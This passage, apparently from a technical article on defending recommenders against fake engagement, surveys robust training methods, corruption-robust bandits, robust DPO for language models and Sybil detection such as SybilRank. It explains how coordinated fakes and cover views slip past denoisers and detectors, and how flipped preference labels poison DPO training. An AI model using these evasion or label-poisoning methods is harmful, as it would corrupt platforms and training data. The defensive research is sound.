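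Fake values shift the median even below its breakdown point. If genuine values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves that no method can guarantee an error below about 1.25 × *f* under Huber contamination when the fraction of fake values, *f*, is small. The median achieves this bound. With 5% fake values, the unavoidable error is about 0.06 standard deviations. The median's sampling error is about 0.04 with 1,000 values and 0.001 with a million, so in a large log nearly all of the error comes from the fakes.

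The median also loses its advantage over the mean when false values have to look plausible. A platform could easily discard a 600-minute watch of a six-minute video. If the four fake viewers in the table each recorded six minutes instead, the mean would rise only from 4 to 4.9, but the median would still rise to 6.

For yes-or-no labels, the median is the majority answer. In the pairs the attacker targeted, 25 false votes changed the majority from A to B, although they were only 20% of the total. A breakdown point of 1/2 guarantees that the median stays within the range of the honest values, but here that range already includes both answers. A majority vote can withstand false votes that make up nearly 50% of the total only if the honest voters all agree.

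A new video with fifty genuine views and a thousand bought ones is far past any of these limits. Robust training algorithms can limit the influence of a small minority of false views, but when most of a video's log is false, they can't identify the genuine views without information from outside the log, such as a trusted seed.

### Between chance and design

Much automated traffic isn't meant to promote anything, such as visits by programs that copy web pages. If these bots choose items completely at random, their effect is like that of random flips. With *N* items, an item that has a share *s* of genuine views ends up with an expected share of

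(1 − f) × s + f ÷ N

which keeps the items in order. But chance can still rearrange the least popular ones. Suppose bots add 50,000 random views to 10,000 videos, or about five each. A video with 1,000 genuine views hardly changes. If one video has four genuine views and another has two, the second will overtake the first about one time in five.

Real bots are unlikely to browse this evenly. A program that starts from a site's front page adds most of its views to videos that are already popular. The errors then depend on the video, so they can change the ranking as an attack would, even though nobody intended to help those videos. Intention matters more once the platform introduces a filter, because a paid attacker has a reason to look for a way around it, while the owner of an untargeted bot may not notice it.

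Some fake accounts also visit random items as cover. Suppose each of the 500 fake accounts in the earlier similarity example watches the popular video, the target and 18 random videos. Together they create 10,000 false records, including 9,000 cover views. These cover views are spread over 100,000 videos, or about one view for every eleven videos, which is close to random corruption. The target's contamination fraction is still 91%, the same as without the cover.

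Cover can therefore make a detector look much better than it is. A detector that deleted only the cover would remove 90% of the false records and leave the attack in place. In a graph model such as LightGCN, where accounts with short histories count for more, deleting the cover would strengthen the attack. The fake accounts would then add 250 to the sum that links the target to the popular video, up from 25 with the cover in place. To judge how well its detector protects rankings, a platform should measure the false records that remain on each item as well as the total removed.

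## Training methods that tolerate corrupted labels

A platform can also choose a training method that limits the harm from fakes its detectors miss. These methods differ mainly in what they assume about the false labels. Some assume that errors happen by chance. Others assume an adversary who can falsify only a limited amount of data, and most of these have guarantees that hold up to that limit.

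### Dropping the labels that fit worst

During training, each logged interaction has a loss, which is high when the model gives that interaction a low probability. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, studied "false positives", meaning clicks on and purchases of items that people turned out to dislike. Early in training, these had a higher loss than interactions that reflected genuine preferences. Later the model memorised both kinds and the difference disappeared.

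Their "truncated loss" uses the early difference:

1. Begin training on all the interactions.
2. In each batch, leave out the logged interactions with the highest loss.
3. Raise the share left out gradually from zero to a maximum, for which 10% to 30% worked best.

A gentler version, the "reweighted loss", keeps every interaction but multiplies its loss by ŷ^β, where ŷ is the model's predicted probability for that interaction. If β is 0.2, an interaction with a predicted probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.98, and one with 2% gets 0.46. *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021) notes that both versions also work with other common loss functions.

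Truncation raised accuracy by an average of 5% to 13%, depending on the model, but it detected false positives poorly. On Amazon book purchases, it discarded nearly half of the false positives, yet only about 10% of the purchases it discarded were false positives. Wang and colleagues describe this as twice as good as discarding at random, but about 7% of the purchases in that dataset were false positives, so discarding at random would have been right about 7% of the time. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from training on easier examples rather than removing errors.

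Later methods look for better signs of error. *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection* (2026) lists several, including one that learns a weight for each interaction while training the model and one that corrects suspicious labels instead of deleting them. *ANCHOR* (2026) attributes the weakness of such methods to a lack of reliable examples of noise, and uses AI agents to simulate users whose noisy clicks are known. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) deals with short videos that are less than a day old and have fewer than 50,000 views. Bought views distort the data on such videos most, but the errors the paper describes come from other causes, such as clickbait and a video's position on the page.

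### Why coordinated fakes pass

An interaction has a low loss if the model gives it a high probability, and fake accounts that all behave the same way are easy to predict. Suppose a model's prediction for an account is roughly the share of similar accounts that watched a video. If 500 fake accounts resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else, and all of them watched the target video, the prediction for each is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero. If an honest viewer watched an obscure film that only one in 50 similar people watched, the prediction is 0.02 and the loss is much higher. Truncating high-loss interactions would therefore drop the honest view and keep the fake ones.

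This depends on the model telling the fakes apart from real fans. The earlier one-number version of matrix factorisation can't, because it groups the 500 fakes with 100,000 fans. Most of those fans never watched the target, so the fake views have a high loss. Real models learn dozens of numbers per account, which may be enough to represent the fakes' taste separately.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, tested a related denoiser, which removes interactions between users and items with dissimilar vectors. They added fake users, equal to 1% of the real ones, to data from the review site Yelp to promote five items that had never appeared in anyone's top 50 recommendations. When the fake users clicked at random, the denoiser cut the average target item's exposure under the recommender LightGCN from 0.38% of real users to 0.06%. When the attack was optimised,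 the denoiser raised exposure from 1.8% to 6.0% (from about 560 people to 1,890).

### Trimming and medians

Trimming also discards the records that fit worst, but it assumes that an adversary has falsified at most a known share ε of them. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply it to a fixed set of comparisons, in which people say which of two sequences of actions they prefer. The attacker can see all the data before choosing which records to alter. The core of the method has three steps:

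1. Start with a rough model of what people prefer.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons that this model makes most likely.
3. Refit the model to those comparisons, and repeat until the fit barely improves.

The attacker can also falsify the descriptions of the options, so Mandal and colleagues first filter these descriptions. They then choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable preferences consistent with the data.

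Their guarantee depends on how varied the comparisons are. If they cover every relevant difference between options, the result falls short of the best possible behaviour by an amount roughly proportional to ε. With less variety, the shortfall grows with the square root of ε or even its fourth root. For ε = 1%, the three shortfalls are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, each multiplied by constants that depend on the problem.

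Variety matters because trimming can backfire when all the votes compare the same pair. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 honest voters preferred A to B, and an attacker added 25 votes for B. Trimming 20% of the 125 votes is meant to remove those 25, but it removes 25 honest votes for A instead, because the 100 votes that fit together best are the 65 for B and 35 of the 60 for A. B's lead grows from 5 votes to 30. Only other comparisons involving A and B could reveal the problem.

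Median-of-means protects an average, such as a video's mean watch time:

1. Split the values at random into groups.
2. Average each group.
3. Take the median of those averages.

If fewer than half of the groups contain a fake, the result lies between the lowest and highest averages of the clean groups, however extreme the fakes are. With 1,000 watch times in 25 groups, ten fakes can affect at most ten groups, but thirteen could affect a majority, although they are only 1.3% of the data. The method therefore works better against a few extreme values than against a bulk purchase of a thousand fake views.

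### Voting among many models

Another approach limits how much any account can affect the result. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, do this by training many recommenders on small random groups of users:

1. Draw a random group of users, such as 500 out of 6,040.
2. Train a recommender on that group alone and record what it recommends to each member.
3. Repeat this many times, 100,000 in their experiments.
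4. Recommend to each person the items that the most recommenders chose.

A fake account affects only the recommenders whose group includes it. Jia and colleagues prove that at least *r* of a person's *N* recommendations stay the same with up to *e* fake accounts, whatever those accounts do. They calculate *r* for each person from how clearly the votes favour the winning items.

The protection weakens quickly as *e* grows. The share of groups containing no fakes is about 92% with one fake account, 42% with ten, and less than 1% with 60, which is 1% of the users. Jia and colleagues designed the guarantee for attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general, and it doesn't protect any particular place in the list. If *r* is seven out of ten, the other three places could all go to items the attacker wants to promote.

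### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a recommender for attacks by disturbing it during training:

1. Calculate the ordinary loss.
2. Find the small change to the users' and items' vectors that would increase the loss most, within a size limit.
3. Adjust the model to reduce both the ordinary loss and the loss after that change.

Changing the vectors slightly during training makes the model depend less on their exact values, which fake accounts can shift. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks mostly affected the users whose behaviour the model fitted best. Their method, VAT, therefore makes larger changes to those users' vectors and smaller changes to everyone else's.

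The table gives their results on the Yelp data with the same 1% of fake users. Exposure is the percentage of real users who saw the average target in their top 50. Accuracy is the hit rate for genuine recommendations in the top 20.

| Defence | Exposure: LightGCN, random clicks | Exposure: LightGCN, optimised attack | Exposure: matrix factorisation, optimised attack | Accuracy: matrix factorisation, no attack |
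|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 1.76 | 0.15 | 3.76 |
| Similarity denoiser | 0.06 | 5.97 | 0.33 | 3.41 |
| Fraud detector | 0.43 | 1.60 | 0.13 | 3.73 |
| Adversarial training, same limit for all | 0.29 | 1.14 | 0.10 | 4.09 |
| VAT | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 4.11 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy here by about 9%, probably because it also reduces overfitting. Under LightGCN, VAT roughly halved the optimised attack's reach, but about 290 people still saw the average target. Under matrix factorisation, the difference between the two kinds of adversarial training was well within the variation between runs.

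The theory behind adversarial training is weaker than the theory behind the voting method. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) proves, for a simplified recommender, that adversarial training gives a lower error than ordinary training if the changes to the vectors are small enough. But this limit on the changes doesn't establish how many fake accounts the system can withstand.

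### Learning while the fakes arrive

The methods so far learn from a fixed log. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and observes only the reward for that choice. A website faces this problem when it picks an advert for each visitor and records whether they click. Regret is the total reward the algorithm misses by not always choosing the best option. If the best advert would have earned 5,000 clicks and the algorithm's choices earned 4,000, its regret is 1,000 clicks.

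*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) adds an adversary to the stochastic bandit problem, motivated partly by click fraud. For example, a bot can repeatedly make searches that trigger a rival's advert and never click on it. The total corruption *C* is the largest change the adversary makes to any option's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. For clicks, *C* is the number of rounds with a falsified result.

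A standard algorithm tries every option a few times and permanently drops those that look worse. An adversary who falsifies a few early results can get the best option dropped, and the algorithm never tries it again. Lykouris and colleagues instead run several copies of the algorithm:

1. In each round, pick one copy at random. Each copy is half as likely to be picked as the one before it.
2. Let that copy choose an option, and show the result only to that copy.
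3. When a copy drops an option, drop it from all the faster copies too.

The fast copies learn quickly but are easily corrupted by falsified results. A copy that runs in one round out of 1,024 receives, on average, only about one of 1,000 falsified results, so it can correct the faster copies, but only slowly.

The resulting regret grows in proportion to *C*, and the algorithm doesn't need to be given *C* in advance. Some growth with *C* is unavoidable. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and an adversary makes them look identical for *C* rounds. The learner can do no better than choose at random in those rounds, so it loses *C*/2 in reward on average.

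*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) greatly reduced the regret caused by corruption. Its algorithm never permanently drops an option. It works in periods of increasing length, tries weaker options less often, and bases each period's choices only on the results of the previous one, so old fakes lose their influence. With *K* options, corruption of size *C* adds an amount proportional to *K* × *C* to the regret instead of multiplying it. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends this work to ranked lists, which are closer to what a recommender shows.

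These guarantees are most useful when *C* is small compared with the number of rounds. If an adversary falsifies 0.5% of a million rounds and there are ten options, *K* × *C* is 50,000, or 5% of the rounds. Because *C* grows in proportion to the number of rounds, that 5% doesn't shrink as the algorithm keeps learning.

In a dueling bandit, the algorithm offers two options and learns only which one the person prefers. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) assumes a stronger adversary, who sees both options and the true answer before deciding whether to flip it, and *C* is the number of flips. The algorithm gives less weight to the comparisons it is most uncertain about, because a false answer there would change its estimates most, but this also reduces the weight of honest answers about unfamiliar options.

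If *d* numbers describe each option and there are *T* rounds, the regret is roughly

d√T + dC

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how sharply preferences respond to differences in quality. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In a million rounds, 1,000 flips at most double the regret in this formula. But the algorithm needs an upper limit for *C* in advance. If the adversary exceeds that limit, the guarantee fails, and regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

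### Preferences between pairs of answers

Developers also use comparisons to train language models. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to produce the one that people preferred.

*ROPO* (2024) proves that random flips distort DPO in the way described earlier for rankings. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects this when the flip rate ε is known. It replaces the loss for each pair with

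((1 − ε) × loss with the label as recorded − ε × loss with the label reversed) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

A weighted sum of the loss for the recorded label and the loss for the opposite label can equal, on average, the loss on clean labels. If 20% of labels are flipped, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The upper bound on error rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. This factor is 1.7 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%.

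The correction doesn't work against targeted label flips. Suppose 1% of all labels are false, but an attacker has flipped 60% of the labels on one topic. A true preference of 0.9 on that topic becomes 0.42 in the data, and correcting for a 1% flip rate leaves it at 0.42.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates, for each comparison, the probability that its label was flipped. A comparison with a probability of 50% has no effect on training, and one with a higher probability can be treated as if its label were reversed. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty in people's preferences. Its version of DPO protects against shifts in the recorded preferences, whatever their cause.

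*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces the weight of preference pairs whose labels look suspicious. The paper compares each model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate would be a tie. Ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. The reweighted version averaged 54.1%, about the same as the best recent alternative. It flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. When 10% of the labels were flipped, fewer than a quarter of the flagged labels were actually wrong, which is a good reason to reduce a flagged label's weight instead of reversing it.

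| Method | How it treats false preferences | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| *Provably Robust DPO* | Random, at the same rate everywhere | The flip rate |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Likelier for some comparisons than others | Estimates the rates itself |
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | As unreliable labels to down-weight, tested on injected flips | Nothing about which labels are false |
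| *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* | As uncertainty in the recorded preferences | How much uncertainty to allow for |
| Mandal and colleagues | Chosen by an attacker who has seen the data | The largest share altered |
| Di and colleagues | Chosen by an attacker who sees each answer | The largest number of flips |

### Honest people who look like outliers

Many of these methods give less weight to records that the model fits poorly, which also include genuine records from people with unusual tastes. *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2026) shows how this harms less popular items. A model has few examples of such items, so even records of genuine interest in them can have a high loss. In one test on Yelp data, these genuine records had higher losses early in training than noisy records did.

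Suppose 80% of the genuine interactions in a log are with popular items and 20% with unpopular ones. If denoising gives the two groups average weights of 0.9 and 0.6, respectively, the popular group's total weight grows from 4 times the unpopular group's to 6 times. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, recommendations often covered fewer different items after denoising. With LightGCN on Yelp and on Amazon books, training with any of the six existing denoisers they tested also gave less accurate recommendations than training on the raw log.

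Limits on influence can have a similar drawback. If only 12 of the 6,040 users in Jia and colleagues' data loved a certain film, a random group of 500 would include about one of them on average. Most recommenders trained on such groups would have too little evidence to suggest the film to anyone.

Zeng and colleagues respond by denoising unpopular items less. If a denoiser gives an interaction the weight *w*, they change it to

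(1 − s) + s × w

where *s* is close to 1 for the most popular items and close to 0 for the least popular. They mostly calculate *s* as the square root of an item's popularity relative to the most popular item. An item with 1% of the top item's popularity then has an *s* of 0.1, and a weight of 0.63 rises to 0.96. On Yelp this raised one matrix-factorisation model's recall, the share of liked items that appeared in its top 50, from 8.6% without denoising to 9.7%. With LightGCN, the raw log was still better, at 12.2% compared with 11.4%.

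This adjustment works well for accidental clicks, which mostly happen on items that many people see, but it is risky for fake engagement. A new video with 50 real views and 1,000 bought ones is also unpopular by this measure, so the adjustment would restore most of the fake views' weight as well.

Wang and colleagues partly answer the objection by showing that their denoising helped both active users and users with few interactions. But someone who watches little may still have common tastes, so this doesn't show that it helped people with unusual tastes.

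If 100 people who speak a minority language all play the same new song, their rows in the log can look exactly like those of 100 fake accounts. A method that uses only the log then has to treat both groups the same way. To remove only the fake accounts, a platform needs other evidence, such as who controls each account.

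## Finding accounts controlled by one party

Accounts that behave alike may belong to many fans or to one seller. Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that one party can present many identities to a computer system unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. The only exceptions require conditions that no large system is likely to meet.

### Tests that one party can pass many times

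Without an authority, a system can only set newcomers a task that should be too much for one party to do many times over, such as solving a mathematical puzzle within a time limit. Douceur found four limits to this:

- A party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest participant that the system admits can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the system tests newcomers at different times, one party can create any number of identities, because it reuses the same computer for each test.
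- If the system accepts anyone for whom *q* existing members vouch, *q* conspirators can vouch for any number of fakes.
- If honest members don't test newcomers at the same time, even a party with minimal resources can persuade separate groups of them to vouch for different identities.

Platforms test accounts one at a time, as people register. Douceur's argument implies that such a test can slow a seller down and raise the cost of each account, but can't limit how many accounts the seller eventually gets.

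A platform is a central authority, but it can't guarantee that each account belongs to a different person unless it knows who the people are. Douceur also warned designers about relying on someone else's authority without realising it. A platform that checks phone numbers relies on phone companies in this way, because the check's effectiveness depends on how freely they hand out numbers.

### Links that fakes can't make alone

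Friendships are another source of evidence on social networks. The operator of fake accounts can link them to one another freely, but a link to a real person requires that person's consent. Researchers call a link between a fake account and a real one an attack edge. If attack edges are rare, the fake accounts as a group are only weakly connected to the real ones, however many fakes there are.

Most methods use random walks to look for this passage. A random walk moves from an account to one of its friends at random, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. A short walk that starts from a real person seldom reaches a fake account. SybilGuard and SybilLimit compared the paths of many walks, and SybilInfer used walks to estimate statistically which accounts were honest. All three required a lot of computation on networks with millions of users.

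Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, introduced a faster method called SybilRank, which calculates where the walks would end without tracing each one:

1. Inspect some accounts by hand and choose real ones as trusted seeds.
2. Divide a fixed amount of trust among the seeds.
3. In each round, have every account split all its trust equally among its friends and keep only what it receives from them.
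4. Stop after about log *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of accounts.
5. Divide each account's trust by its number of friends.
6. Rank the accounts by the result and inspect them from the bottom up.

Suppose A to F are six real people who are all friends with one another, and W to Z are four fake accounts that all link to one another. The only attack edge joins F and W. A and B are the seeds, and each starts with 220 units of trust. For ten accounts, log₂ *n* is about 3.3, so trust spreads for three rounds.

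| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, each | 5 | 220 | 44 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 13.5 |
| C, D and E, each | 5 | 0 | 88 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 13.8 |
| F | 6 | 0 | 88 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 12.4 |
| W | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 11.7 | 2.9 |
| X, Y and Z, each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

In the first round, A sends 44 units to each of five friends and receives 44 from B. Trust first reaches W in the second round, through F. All four fakes end up far below the real accounts. If the rounds continued indefinitely, every account's score would approach 10 and the difference would disappear, so the rounds have to stop early. Dividing by the number of friends keeps real people with few friends from ranking low and fakes with many friends from ranking high.

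Cao and colleagues prove that, in a network of *n* accounts, the number of fakes that can rank above real accounts is at most a constant times *g* × log *n*, if the attacker obtains *g* attack edges at random places and trust spreads quickly among the real users. If the constant were 1, 100 attack edges in a network of 11 million accounts would let through at most about 2,300 fakes, whether the attacker had created ten thousand or ten million. But if every fake has a real friend, *g* is at least as large as the number of fakes, and the limit no longer excludes any of them.

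### Results at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the complete friendship network of Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with about 11 million accounts. They inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all were fake. They then sampled accounts higher up the list. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share of fake accounts fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%.

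Tuenti had been relying on user reports, but only about 5% of the reported accounts it inspected were fake. Checking the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest would take about 570 hours of work and find 180,000 fakes. Finding that many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

These figures measure precision, and Tuenti didn't allow the researchers to publish how many fakes SybilRank missed. The network also suited the method because people could join only by invitation, which gave every fake at least one link. The researchers excluded very new accounts from the calculation because a new user with few friends looks much like a fake. This exclusion matters little for a spammer who operates for months, but a seller could deliver an order of views from new accounts before SybilRank considered them.

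### When real people accept strangers

In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues tested how hard attack edges are to obtain by running 102 fake accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. The accounts first sent friend requests to 5,053 random users, and 976 (19%) accepted, according to Route Fifty's *'Socialbot' fools Facebook, and users give up their info* (2011). By the end, the accounts had sent 8,570 requests, and users had accepted 3,055, according to Adweek's *Beware*. These figures imply that users accepted 59% of the later requests, perhaps because the fakes by then had friends in common with the people they approached.

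That is an average of 30 real friends per fake, far too many for SybilRank's limit to be useful. In the ten-account example, if each fake befriends a different one of C, D, E and F, the fakes score 5.3 and the lowest real account scores 10.2. If each fake befriends all four, the fakes score 5.4 and the lowest real account scores 6.1, a gap that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation on a large network.

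Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for fakes made in bulk, whose operators put little effort into each account. As evidence, they showed that random walks from fakes at Tuenti took much longer to spread through the network than walks from ordinary users. But SybilRank itself had found those fakes, so they were likely to be the ones with few attack edges (links to real users). On Renren, a Chinese social network, 70% of the fakes that another team detected had no links to other fakes.

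Honest communities can also have few links to the rest of a network. W, X, Y and Z could be four exchange students whose only local friend is F, and their scores would be the same. Cao and colleagues therefore used a program to divide Tuenti's network into communities and looked for seeds in each major one, inspecting about 100 accounts in total. This protects large communities, but a small isolated group without a seed could still rank near the bottom.

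Later methods use the fact that some people are more careful than others about accepting friend requests. *Integro* predicts which real users are likely to accept requests from fake accounts, gives their links less weight, and then spreads trust from a known real account. It ranked Tuenti's users significantly better than SybilRank did. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which Facebook researchers designed for new accounts that have sent only a few friend requests. SybilEdge classifies an account by whom it sends requests to and how those people respond, and it reached an AUC above 0.9.

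Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, propose sending test requests from a dummy account to a limited number of users to see who refuses. If a real user always refuses fake accounts, anyone that user has accepted must be real. If that person also always refuses fakes, their friends must be real too. In practice people aren't so consistent, and a single mistake could cause the method to label a fake account as real, along with every account it has accepted.

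### Accounts without friends

Many accounts that watch videos or play songs have no friends on the platform, so a friendship graph contains nothing about them. A platform can instead connect accounts that use the same device, payment card, phone number or internet address. Unlike an attack edge, which makes a fake account look more real, a shared card makes it look more likely that one party controls both accounts. Operators run many accounts on the same equipment to save money. If a seller runs 1,000 accounts on 50 phones, each phone connects 20 accounts, and avoiding those links would mean buying 950 more phones.

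Shared equipment, such as the family tablet in He and Loh's list of signals, is weak evidence on its own. Thousands of strangers may share a university's internet address. A sensible rule is to give a link less weight when many accounts share the same item, and to look for accounts that share several unusual items. This still won't catch infected television boxes, because each has its own home connection.

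Similar behaviour can also connect accounts. *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Xue and colleagues, 2026) links each visit to a shopping site with the pages opened during it. The detector describes a visit by its own features, such as speed and length, and by the features of its pages and of other visits to the same pages. The researchers tested it on two weeks of traffic with about 80,000 genuine visits. Bots made up about 5% of the data, and some were scripts the researchers had added.

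With a threshold meant to flag about 1% of genuine visits, the detector caught 90% of the bots, compared with 75% for a model that classified each visit separately. Its AUC was 0.97, against 0.91 for the other model. On visits to pages that hadn't appeared in training, the AUCs fell to 0.89 and 0.72. The graph helped only after Zhao and colleagues removed files that nearly every visit loads, such as style sheets, because these linked nearly all visits to one another. The detector also needed about three page views for a reliable result, so it would be less reliable for an account that plays one video and leaves.

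### Detectors that learn from the graph

Zhao and colleagues' detector is a graph neural network. Like LightGCN, it mixes each account's numbers with those of its neighbours, but its numbers initially describe the account's profile and posts. It learns from labelled examples which mixtures indicate a bot. Most recent detectors of this kind use collections of labelled Twitter accounts, such as TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 and MGTAB.

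*HW-GNN* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that looks for places where an account differs sharply from its neighbours. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) presents BotHP, which describes each account twice, once with its neighbours and once without. The table compares both with models that ignored the links between accounts. F1 combines precision with the share of bots caught, and a perfect score is 100.

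| Detector | Data | Measure | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HW-GNN | TwiBot-20 | F1 | 81.7 | 91.5 |
| HW-GNN | TwiBot-22 | F1 | 53.8 | 62.0 |
| HW-GNN | MGTAB | F1 | 84.7 | 89.4 |
| BotHP | TwiBot-20 | Accuracy | 85.6% | 87.7% |
| BotHP | MGTAB | Accuracy | 87.3% | 91.5% |

The BotHP rows are the fairer test of what the links add, because they compare the full detector with a version without its graph component, while HW-GNN is compared with a separate, simpler model.

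The BotHP study also includes figures that test the attack-edge premise. In MGTAB, 92% of links join two humans or two bots, compared with about 61% if accounts had linked at random. In TwiBot-20, the corresponding figures are 53% and 51%. Bots there connect to humans almost as readily as to one another, so a method like SybilRank would have very little information for telling them apart. However, following someone on Twitter doesn't require their consent, so these links are much weaker evidence than mutual friendships.

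High scores on one collection of accounts don't carry over to another. BotRGCN, an older graph detector, reached 86% accuracy on TwiBot-20 in Liu and colleagues' tests. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), it was trained on a 2015 collection instead and reached only 63% on TwiBot-20, where calling every account a bot would be right about 56% of the time.

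Qiao and colleagues' own method converts profiles to text and has a language model summarise each account's posts. It then trains a model on 13 collections, discouraging it from learning features specific to any one of them. The method scored 79.8% on TwiBot-20 without using any links. Adding any of five kinds of graph network gave between 79.1% and 79.6%, so the links gave no measurable benefit on unfamiliar data.

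An account's history may be harder to fake than its posts, although sellers do offer aged accounts. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.977 on 2,432 Twitter accounts using only features such as age, follower counts and profile details, compared with 0.830 using text. But 46% of the humans in the dataset had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so the model may partly have learned to distinguish prominent people from obscure ones.

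All these collections label accounts as bots or humans, not by who controls them. An openly automated weather account is a bot but not part of a Sybil group, while 50 accounts that one person runs by hand may all look human. To find common ownership, a platform needs evidence that connects the accounts, such as shared equipment or synchronised behaviour.

### Raising the cost of an identity

Platforms can also make each additional account expensive. Phone checks add only a little to the cost, at the prices in the Cambridge index. Platforms can raise it by rejecting virtual numbers, which companies buy in bulk and which often carry data that identifies the provider. Numbers from ordinary SIM cards are much harder to tell from a normal customer's, according to the University of Cambridge. A seller can also use one card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms and recover its cost from many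 customers, so each platform's check adds only a fraction of the card's price.

Identity documents come closer to the authority that Douceur's argument requires. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only trusted certification could eliminate such attacks completely, but that somebody has to ensure each person gets only one identity, in practice by a manual or in-person check. The authority must also detect and cancel stolen identities. Document checks let a company connect users' legal names to everything they watch. People without documents lose access, and people with good reasons to remain anonymous may lose it too.

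Personhood credentials are meant to avoid the loss of privacy. In the 2024 proposal *Personhood credentials*, by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, an issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have its credential. The holder can prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing who they are. The site can recognise a second account from the same credential, but two sites can't match their records to follow one person.

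World, formerly Worldcoin, began issuing a credential of this kind in 2023, after scanning people's irises, and expanded to the United States in 2025. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting iris data in Spain. Any issuer has to keep some record to compare new applicants with, and that record could leak. If it contains an iris pattern, the person can't replace it as they would a password.

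Accepting several issuers would help people who can't or won't use a particular one. But if a platform accepts five issuers that don't compare their records, one person can open five accounts. Accepting fewer issuers would limit accounts more strictly, but it would also shut out more people and give each issuer more power.

A seller could get around even a perfect credential by paying 1,000 people to lend theirs. Credentials would still be an improvement, because the seller would have to find and pay a new person for each account instead of buying another phone number. In the poorest places, though, a small payment might be enough, and lenders could lose access to a service they use themselves if the platform bans their accounts.

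## Weighting each account by how far it is trusted

A platform that can't tell a fake account from a real one can keep both and limit each one's influence. It gives every account a trust weight and multiplies the account's votes or views by it. The hard part is working out the weights, but an honest person misjudged as fake loses only some influence and keeps their account. A fake that no detector catches has little effect until it has earned some trust.

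### Why trust needs a starting point

One approach computes each account's weight from who follows, rates or vouches for whom, without favouring anyone in advance. Such a method is symmetric, meaning that an account's score depends only on its position in the network. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that every symmetric reputation system is open to Sybil attacks, as Traupman recounts.

In a network of 1,000 accounts, an attacker can create 1,000 fakes and copy the whole pattern of links among the real accounts, without linking any fake to a real account. The network then consists of two identical halves. If weights depend only on the pattern of links, the most trusted real account and its copy must have the same weight, because nothing in the pattern distinguishes them.

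Only outside information can distinguish the real half from the copy, so the method must start from a trusted seed, as SybilRank does. Trust then spreads from the seed through the real half and never reaches the copy. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no reputation system can be generalisable, free of any trusted party and resistant to Sybil accounts all at once.

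A seed doesn't always give enough protection when scores are used as votes. Some methods guarantee only that no fake can score higher than its owner's main account. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that an attacker can still profit, because 300 fakes that each score slightly less than the main account have a large combined score. A voting system therefore has to limit the combined influence of an attacker's fakes.

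### Earning influence by predicting well

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method they introduced in 2007, the influence limiter, which makes accounts earn their influence. It runs separately for each person who receives recommendations. For a user called Ana, it works like this:

1. Predict how likely Ana is to enjoy an item.
2. When another account rates the item, calculate how far that rating would move the prediction.
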